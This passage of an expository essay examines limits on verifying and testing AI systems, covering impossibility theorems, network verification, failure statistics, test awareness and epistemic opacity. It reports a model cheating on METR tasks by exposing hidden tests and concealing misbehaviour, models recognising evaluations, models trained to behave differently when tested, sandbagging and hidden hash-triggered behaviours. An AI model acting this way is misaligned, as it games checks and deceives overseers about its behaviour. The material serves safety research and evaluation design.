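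Telling $A$ that it is safe wouldn't help. If $A$ used that assumption in the same proof, it would answer "yes" and be wrong. Developers could build a better system that answers correctly about $G$, but another program would do to the new system what $G$ does to $A$.

The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests. "Safe" here means only that a system never makes false claims, so a system could delete a user's files without warning and still count as safe, even though a minor factual error would make it unsafe. The definition of "AGI" is also very demanding, since failing a single contrived problem disqualifies a system. People have the same kind of blind spot. Alice can't truthfully answer "yes" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", although her friends may know that she will answer "no". Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general,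 and they acknowledge that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

In the FORC 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replace "safe" and "AGI" with the more modest terms "accurate" and "human-level reasoning", which fit the definitions much better. They also extend the result from halting to other semantic properties, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. Another theorem covers systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. Even if those probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, a system that always finishes must decline to answer about some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

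None of this shows that a system can't be proven safe. The theorem assumes a system that is safe and trusted, perhaps because people have a proof, and shows that the system must leave at least one question unanswered. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. For most purposes, leaving a question unanswered would be a minor drawback in a system that never makes a false claim.

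### Proofs about actual neural networks

Engineers can't verify today's neural networks because the computation takes too long, not because the problem is uncomputable. A network with a fixed input size always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, so a procedure for checking it exists.

Many networks use a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network whose input $x$ is between −1 and 1 and whose output is

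$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. A quick method is to find the range of each part separately. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because both parts can't be large at once. If we instead consider positive and negative inputs separately, $y$ equals $x$ in the first case and $-x$ in the second, and neither exceeds 1.

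Splitting into cases gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is always fast. They also built a tool, Reluplex, that avoided most of the splitting. They used it to prove properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, for instance that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so splitting every one would have produced up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, cases.

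Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network and a specification, both in standard formats. A typical specification for an image classifier is that the network must still classify a certain photograph as a stop sign if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test problems, so nobody could tune a tool to those problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 competition in Lisbon ran all the tools themselves on standard cloud hardware to compare their speed and how well they handled larger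 problems.

Problems in recent rounds have included aircraft controllers, image classifiers and small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These networks are a great advance on 300 ReLUs, but they are still far smaller than a commercial language model, and the properties to be proved are modest. A proof about the stop sign covers one photograph and its near copies. It doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle, and it can't show that the original classification was right. Better algorithms and hardware will probably extend these proofs to larger networks, but people will still have to work out what to prove about a system that answers medical questions or manages a company's email.

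### What should be proved?

All the arguments so far assume that someone has already written down the property to check. Alfonseca and colleagues take a program that harms humans as given, and Melo and colleagues assume that their judge captures what people want. Specifying the right property can be difficult even for small programs. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must output a list in ascending order but forgets to require that it contain the original items. A program that always outputs an empty list meets the specification, and a kernel will accept the proof that it does.

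The best-known plan for dealing with this comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The proof could show that the probability of harm is below some limit instead of ruling harm out entirely.

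Suppose the specification for an office agent forbids deleting the company's backups. Proving that the agent never runs the delete command is feasible, but the agent could also encrypt the backups and lose the key, fill the disk so that new backups fail, or persuade an employee to delete them. To cover the first two, the specification would have to require that the company can recover its files. To cover the third, the world model would have to include how employees respond to persuasive emails. Each change brings the specification closer to what the company wants but makes the proof harder.

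Andrew Dickson made a more general version of this criticism in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, and that nobody has models of human bodies or societies accurate enough for strong guarantees against the threats people worry about most. In a 2016 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and his co-author Dorsa Sadigh raised a related concern, that it may be impossible even to identify all the features of the environment that a model needs to include. Seshia later co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so he evidently didn't consider the problem fatal.

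Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. If an engineer doesn't know how strong the wind will be, she can prove that a drone stays clear of buildings at any wind speed up to 60 km/h. The guarantee then depends only on the wind staying within that limit, which she can monitor. This works well for machines whose surroundings obey known physics, but much less well when the model has to cover how people behave. Engineers can rarely prove that sending an email is safe, for example, if their model allows for every way someone might respond to it.

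Progress since 2024 has been faster on proofs than on specifications. In a 2025 study, *A benchmark for vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, where proofs usually require more detail. Newer models would probably score higher. But the researchers supplied every specification, and getting better at writing proofs doesn't fix a flawed specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a model could write a program that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification.

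## Unverifiability and the limits of testing

Nobody can yet prove that an office agent will leave its company's backups alone, so its developer tests it. If it never touches the backups in 1,000 simulated tasks, she should trust it more, and she can use statistics to estimate how much more.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent deletes the backups on a randomly chosen task. If the tasks are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they don't reject satisfies

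$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without deleting the backups, the developer can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that it deletes them on fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires about three million tests without a deletion. Even that might not be enough for a popular model, because at a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures every day.

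Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the limit to about $4.6/n$, so she needs only about 50% more tests to keep the limit the same. But showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported that none of their patients had complications. A surgeon with 60 such patients can rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

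"95% confidence" doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below $3/n$. To get a probability, one also has to say how plausible different failure rates were before the tests, and this choice matters a lot when the tests find no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so by the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But a doctor who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure from the start that its risk was below 0.75%, could lower that limit to 0.11% after the same 167 patients. Her limit is far below 1.8% because it also depends on what she believed before seeing the results. An AI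 developer who expects her model to be safe before testing it could get a lower limit in the same way, but it's much less clear what her expectation is based on.

Using the upper limit on an error rate can also lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. If the doctors had assumed the highest false-alarm rate that the rule of three allows, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. A better estimate of that rate, based on all the available information, gave a chance of about 5%. Someone who assumed the highest false-alarm rate for a program that monitors an AI agent could likewise take its first alarm too lightly.

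### What aircraft engineers found

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test software to see it fail once, if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy running, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

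Littlewood and Strigini put the problem another way. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about its reliability beforehand. With a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability that the program runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000. The observer can be 95% sure only that it will run for about another 53 hours. Anyone who concludes from the same 1,000 hours that the program will probably run for a million must have mostly believed this before the test.

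Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first and the rest take longer to find. In the testing of one command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

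A developer might point to her track record instead. If she has built $n$ systems and all of them met the requirement, then an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Eight successes out of eight give an estimated 90% chance that the ninth system will succeed, far below the assurance people want for an aircraft. The estimate also depends on the ninth system resembling the other eight, but AI developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

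In a 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people have the resources to collect. They rejected some writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

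Language models fit this description well. A large developer can run thousands of copies of a model and ask it three million short questions, but checking the answers at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another model to check them. If that model misses half of all failures, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate only doubles. But if it never recognises a certain type of failure, finding no failures places no limit on how often that type occurs.

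### Three assumptions and a language model

The rule of three also requires that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as real use, and that the system does not change.

People rarely write three million test questions from scratch. They might write 300 templates and have a program produce 10,000 versions of each by changing names, dates and amounts. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on the template, the developer has effectively run about 300 independent tests, and her upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of one in a million. Similarly, asking the same question repeatedly shows how much the answers to that question vary, but not how the agent would answer other questions.

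Test cases also have to represent real use, with each kind of task appearing as often as it will in practice. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A language model has an even wider range of environments. Customers use it for purposes nobody foresaw when the developer wrote the tests, and some look for requests that make it misbehave. An attacker who finds one such request can send it a million times, so its frequency in the test set has little to do with its frequency in use.

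The condition that the system stays the same is the easiest to overlook. When a developer fixes a fault found in testing, the result is, strictly speaking, a new system with no test record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards without failures. Engineers can see which lines of ordinary software have changed, but developers often fix a language model by training it further, which can change any of its weights. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code changed how models talked about subjects unrelated to programming. Developers also change the instructions a model receives, connect it to new tools and replace it every few months, often without repeating all the earlier tests.

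A test that finds a failure is informative whether or not these conditions hold. The conditions matter when someone wants to conclude that failures are rare because testing found none.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail, so it ignores how likely a model was to comply with a dangerous request it refused. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this likelihood to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

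The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses to the query, or calculate it directly if the behaviour is producing one particular text. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, but a few have a much larger one. As the number of queries grows, they are more likely to include one of those few.

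Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test set. They had some theoretical reason to expect this pattern, because the extreme values of many different distributions have tails of the same shape.

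For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.03%, so $-\ln Q$ is about 8, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, so $-\ln Q$ is about 4. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved $-\ln Q$. If this pattern continues, $-\ln Q$ will be 2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 14% and 37%. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries might not have seen any failures, but she could forecast that someone will eventually find a query that causes a failure more than a third of the time.

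A behaviour can also become likely over many queries, even if no single query is especially likely to produce it. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. The method also estimates this overall risk.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was less accurate and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates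 because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

They also used the method on choices by an assistant that might worry a developer, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They varied the instructions that set up the assistant for a particular job and asked the model multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

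A tenfold range is wide but still useful. A developer who learns that the worst query will probably work between 2% and 20% of the time knows she has a problem, even if her tests found nothing. The bigger uncertainty is how far the pattern extends. The largest set of queries in the experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test set, but a developer with 1,000 test queries who wants to cover a billion real ones has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation, because the relationship is a straight line on a suitable graph. They may be right, but nobody has checked the line at that distance, and because it is based on only ten points, its slope depends a lot on which queries happened to be in the test set.

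The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it removes only one of the obstacles to testing. If the model misbehaves only on inputs unlike any test query, the ten worst test queries provide no evidence of that misbehavior.

Testers can instead search for rare failures deliberately. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a model's unwanted behaviour without waiting for them to occur by chance. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by ordinary sampling and then trains a copy of the model to produce more like them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts, the baseline needs about a million transcripts to find its first example, just as ordinary testing would. Jones and colleagues point out that searches can also mislead,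 either by turning up failures too rare to matter or by missing common ones because testers looked in the wrong place.

### When two hypotheses fit every result

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this. Researchers had noticed something was wrong when they measured emissions on the road.

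Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes the same problem for language models. In statistics it is called non-identifiability, which means that the available evidence fits two or more different hypotheses equally well. His framework has four parts:

- An *evaluation regime*, $E$, is a testing procedure. It determines a finite set of interactions that the tester can observe.
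- A *hypothesis*, $\theta$, specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction, including those that the tester never sees.
- A *signal*, $Z$, is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as the formatting of a question.
- The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that predicts the same test results as the true one, $\theta^*$.

In symbols, if $P_\theta(D)$ is the probability of test results $D$ under hypothesis $\theta$, the indistinguishability set is

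$$\mathcal{I}(E, \theta^*) = \{\theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D) \text{ for all } D \text{ that } E \text{ can produce}\}.$$

His theorem assumes that the tester sees the model's behaviour in only finitely many interactions, that the model can vary its behaviour with the signal, and that two hypotheses agree on everything the tester sees but disagree elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based only on behaviour under $E$ can determine which hypothesis is true.

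If two hypotheses agree on everything a tester can observe, her observations can't separate them. This is true even without the signal, since two models could also differ on some untested question that has nothing to do with testing. But the rule of three was designed for that kind of difference. If the developer draws her test cases at random from real use, they will probably include any question that comes up often, so the models can differ only on rare ones. The signal removes this protection because it lets two models behave identically in every test but differently in most real interactions, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

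Santos-Grueiro shows how large the difference between testing and real use can be with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use. One agent always takes the safe path, while the other tries a risky shortcut whenever it sees no guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%, so a tester would have no reason to prefer either. In the realistic layouts, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

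He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow one harmless policy when its instructions indicated a test and another when they didn't. This shows that a current type of model can behave this way. He takes it to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would not produce a model with separate policies for tests and real use. The experiment answers the objection only partly, because he trained the model to have two policies, which leaves open how often ordinary training would produce such a model by accident. Cryptographic work shows that someone who deliberately hides a behaviour in a model can make it undetectable by any feasible amount of testing.

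Santos-Grueiro regards behavioural tests as indispensable for measuring ability and catching bad systems, and he accepts that benchmarks are valid for the conditions they cover. He doesn't claim that a model that behaves well in tests is deceiving anyone. A model may depend on a signal only because it learned a fragile habit, like a navigation system that works only where there are road markings. Within the tests, such a habit looks the same as a strategy for passing them. He concludes that purely behavioural evidence can't rule out either explanation, though evidence about internal activity sometimes might.

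### Models that recognise tests

How much this matters in practice depends on whether models can recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions that it may be in a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training reduced the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their chains of thought that someone was probably evaluating them. The researchers found evidence that this awareness affected their behaviour, with covert actions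 becoming rarer when the models were more aware of the evaluation and more common when they were less aware. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

Later that month Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. By February 2026 this problem had led Apollo to decide against giving a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo did some preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

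These figures don't form a trend, since each comes from a different set of tests. They could also be too low, because a model may react to a sign that it is being tested without mentioning it, just as the models in Anthropic's earlier experiment often used hints without mentioning them. The figures are also hard to interpret without a figure for real use. If a model suspects a test in 13% of tests and in 13% of ordinary conversations, its suspicion doesn't help it distinguish between them.

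Developers have tried several ways of correcting for evaluation awareness. One is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This is easy to do, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

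The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real conversations. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit that shows what this can achieve. Let $V$ be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behaviour, and let $I$ be the amount of information, in natural units, that everything the model observes gives it about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

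$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If the model can't tell tests from real use at all, $I$ is zero and the model must behave the same way in both, so a sufficiently realistic test shows how it will behave in real use. But the test has to be very realistic. If the available clues let a model guess correctly 60% of the time, $I$ is about 0.02, and the rate of a behaviour can differ by up to 20 percentage points between tests and real use. A gap that size might be acceptable for an occasional rude reply, but it is far too large for something that should happen less than once in a million uses.

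Realistic tests are also harder to build for agents than for chatbots. A developer can test a chatbot by replaying an old conversation word for word up to the model's next answer. But to test whether an agent would delete a company's backups, she has to simulate the company and its backups, and the agent may realize it is being tested because no employees reply to its emails.

### Three results from one evaluation

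In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

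METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts:

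| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR usually does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair, since the model hasn't completed the task as set, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes measures how good the model is at getting a pass by any means, which someone worried about misuse might also want to know. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. GPT-5.6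 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counted as failure, according to Transformer, and far ahead of it when cheating counted as success.

More tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't settle which figure to use. METR therefore had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It judged from these that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

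METR also noticed that the model often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour or tried to get another copy of itself to do so. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would then probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might either be better behaved or have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't establish which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

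## Whether the limits lie in the system or in the observer

Full access to OpenAI's internal systems might settle METR's doubt, but it wouldn't remove the limits set by Rice's theorem. Since the early 2000s, philosophers of science have debated how far such limits depend on the observer, under the name "epistemic opacity". Most of them came to the subject through computer simulations.

### Humphreys's definitions

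The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that many simulations are opaque because people can't inspect and check most of the steps between the start and the result. In 2009 he defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

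An engineer who joins a bank may not know how its loan software weighs income until she reads the manual the next day, so the software is opaque to her for only a day. A language model with 100 billion weights is much harder to understand. It does roughly one multiplication per weight for each fragment of text, and a person who checked one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 3,000 years for a single fragment. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to people.

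Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, put these definitions into symbols and add a third. Let $K(X,i,t)$ mean that agent $X$ knows element $i$ at time $t$, where $i$ ranges over the relevant elements of the process. Slightly simplified, the process is

- opaque to $X$ at $t$ if $\exists i\;\neg K(X,i,t)$;
- essentially opaque to $X$ if $\forall t\;\exists i\;\neg K(X,i,t)$;
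- fundamentally opaque if $\forall X\;\forall t\;\exists i\;\neg K(X,i,t)$.

To find out whether any program is fundamentally opaque, Boge and Grünke imagine a modest version of Laplace's demon. It knows a program's starting conditions, computes vastly faster than any person and can trace every error that the hardware or software introduces. The simulation software for ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, can involve about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred times as many after translation into machine instructions. The demon could read all of this, though no person ever will, and it could also work through a neural network, since every step is an exact instruction. Boge and Grünke conclude that simulations and neural networks are opaque only because of contingent facts about people. Their candidate for fundamental opacity comes from one version of quantum theory, in which particles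 have precise velocities that no possible experiment could reveal.

### Which elements are relevant?

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear what an epistemically relevant element is. One can divide a climate simulation into a few large steps that each compute the climate's state at a certain date. These steps are clearly relevant, but scientists can look up each result, so the simulation isn't opaque when divided this way. One can also divide it into single additions. Nobody can know all of those, but a scientist who wants to understand why the simulated sea level rises by 0.44 metres hardly needs to. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

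San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree. A process can be more opaque to one agent than to another, and an agent can make it less opaque by studying it. The agent's nature limits how far study can reduce the opacity, though the agent may be able to replace the process with a more transparent one.

A model can also be transparent at one level of description and opaque at another. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, separates the question of how a model works internally from the question of how it relates to whatever it models. Boge and Grünke describe a case where answering the first question does not answer the second. In a study of simulated particle collisions, a network with five hidden layers received little more than the raw measurements, yet it detected new particles better than shallower networks that also received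 quantities physicists had designed for the purpose. The physicists could have listed every arithmetic step the network performed, but the list would not have told them which features of a collision indicated a new particle.

### Opacity that a better observer can't remove

All these accounts, including the ones that criticise Humphreys, measure opacity by what some agent can know or understand. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, thinks this leaves something out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

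1. If an agent's limitations explain why a process is opaque, then removing those limitations should make it less opaque.
2. Some computational processes would stay just as opaque.
3. So the agent's limitations don't explain why those processes are opaque.

The argument depends on whether the second premise has real examples. Rounding is a plausible one. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, discusses it for a different purpose, to show that a simulation is more than the equations it implements. Computers store a limited number of digits, so they round intermediate results. If a machine keeps four digits, its total for 1000, 0.4 and 0.4 depends on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1000 and adds 0.4, it gets 1000.4, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 1000.8,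 which it rounds to 1001.

The chips that run large neural networks perform many additions at once, and the order can vary from run to run, which can slightly change the result. This usually has no visible effect, but when two fragments of text are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the model picks. Suppose an office agent deletes the company's backups, but doesn't do so when investigators rerun it with the same weights and input. If nobody recorded the order of the additions, the investigators may never find out what made the difference. More intelligence wouldn't help them, because many different orders could have led to the same deletion.

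So Alvarado is right that some opacity doesn't come from limited cognitive ability. But the investigators' problem still depends on their situation, since a log of the additions would have solved it. Humphreys's first definition covers this case because it concerns what an agent knows at a given time, whatever the reason for her ignorance. Boge and Grünke's demon wouldn't have the problem. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, points out that aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash, and that language models have no equivalent.

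Alvarado could find a stronger example in the networks whose internal activity fits two different algorithms equally well. The demon would know every number in such a network and still have two accounts of how it works. A cleverer observer couldn't choose between them either, and no log would help. One can reply that the demon isn't ignorant of anything, because there may be no further fact about which algorithm the network uses. I don't think anyone can settle this without first answering Beisbart's question about which elements are relevant.

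### Who faces which limit

Beisbart (2026) suggests that one can use "opacity" either for several difficulties or for a single one. The broader meaning is more useful for AI systems, provided one sorts the difficulties it covers. A good way to sort them is by which observers face them.

Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, so it looks like the best candidate for a limit that has nothing to do with the observer. But the order of its quantifiers matters. If $C$ is a checker and $p$ a program, the theorem implies

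$$\forall C\;\exists p:\ C \text{ fails on } p, \quad\text{and not}\quad \exists p\;\forall C:\ C \text{ fails on } p.$$

Every checker fails on at least one program, but there is no program on which every checker fails. For any program, either the checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is correct, although people may have no way of knowing which.

Other limits can't be overcome by any feasible amount of computation, but an observer with the right information can avoid them. For example, a program might read a 256-bit number, scramble it with a cryptographic hash function, and delete the backups if the result matches a stored value. Even for someone who can read the code, the only known way to find a number that triggers the deletion is to guess, which would take on the order of $10^{77}$ attempts. The programmer doesn't have to guess, because she picked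 the secret number and wrote it down.

Length and memory limit people much more than machines. A chip takes a fraction of a second to do the multiplications that would take a person 3,000 years, and a program can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Lack of access usually affects outsiders rather than developers, though even a developer can't see the emails that her agent will receive next week.

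| Who faces the limit | Unexplainability | Unpredictability | Unverifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | Nothing for a single decision, since a list of the steps always exists | Foreseeing what every possible program will do | Deciding whether every possible program is safe |
| Every feasible computation | Finding the smallest sufficient reason, in the worst case | Finding the input that triggers a hidden behaviour | Exact proofs about large networks, in the worst case |
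| People, but not machines | Following billions of steps | Foreseeing moves better than their own | Reading a very long proof |
| Outsiders, but not developers | Seeing which internal features led to an answer | Running a private copy first | Looking for internal signs that a model recognises tests |

Each property appears in several rows, so none of the three lies entirely in the system or entirely in the observer. Unexplainability depends most on people, because its definition requires that they can understand the explanation. A developer with a copy of the system and its input can often predict what it will do. The regress of verifiers prevents everyone from reaching complete certainty, but it does not rule out lower levels of confidence.

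Whether the limits are intrinsic or relative is a poor question because they depend on both the system and the observer, just as whether a shelf is out of reach depends on both its height and the person reaching for it. A developer can build a system that is easier to check, or give the people who check it better tools and more access.

### Changing the observer and keeping the system

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of researchers who didn't know about this objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. In a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough for auditors to identify models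 that deliberately did badly on tests.

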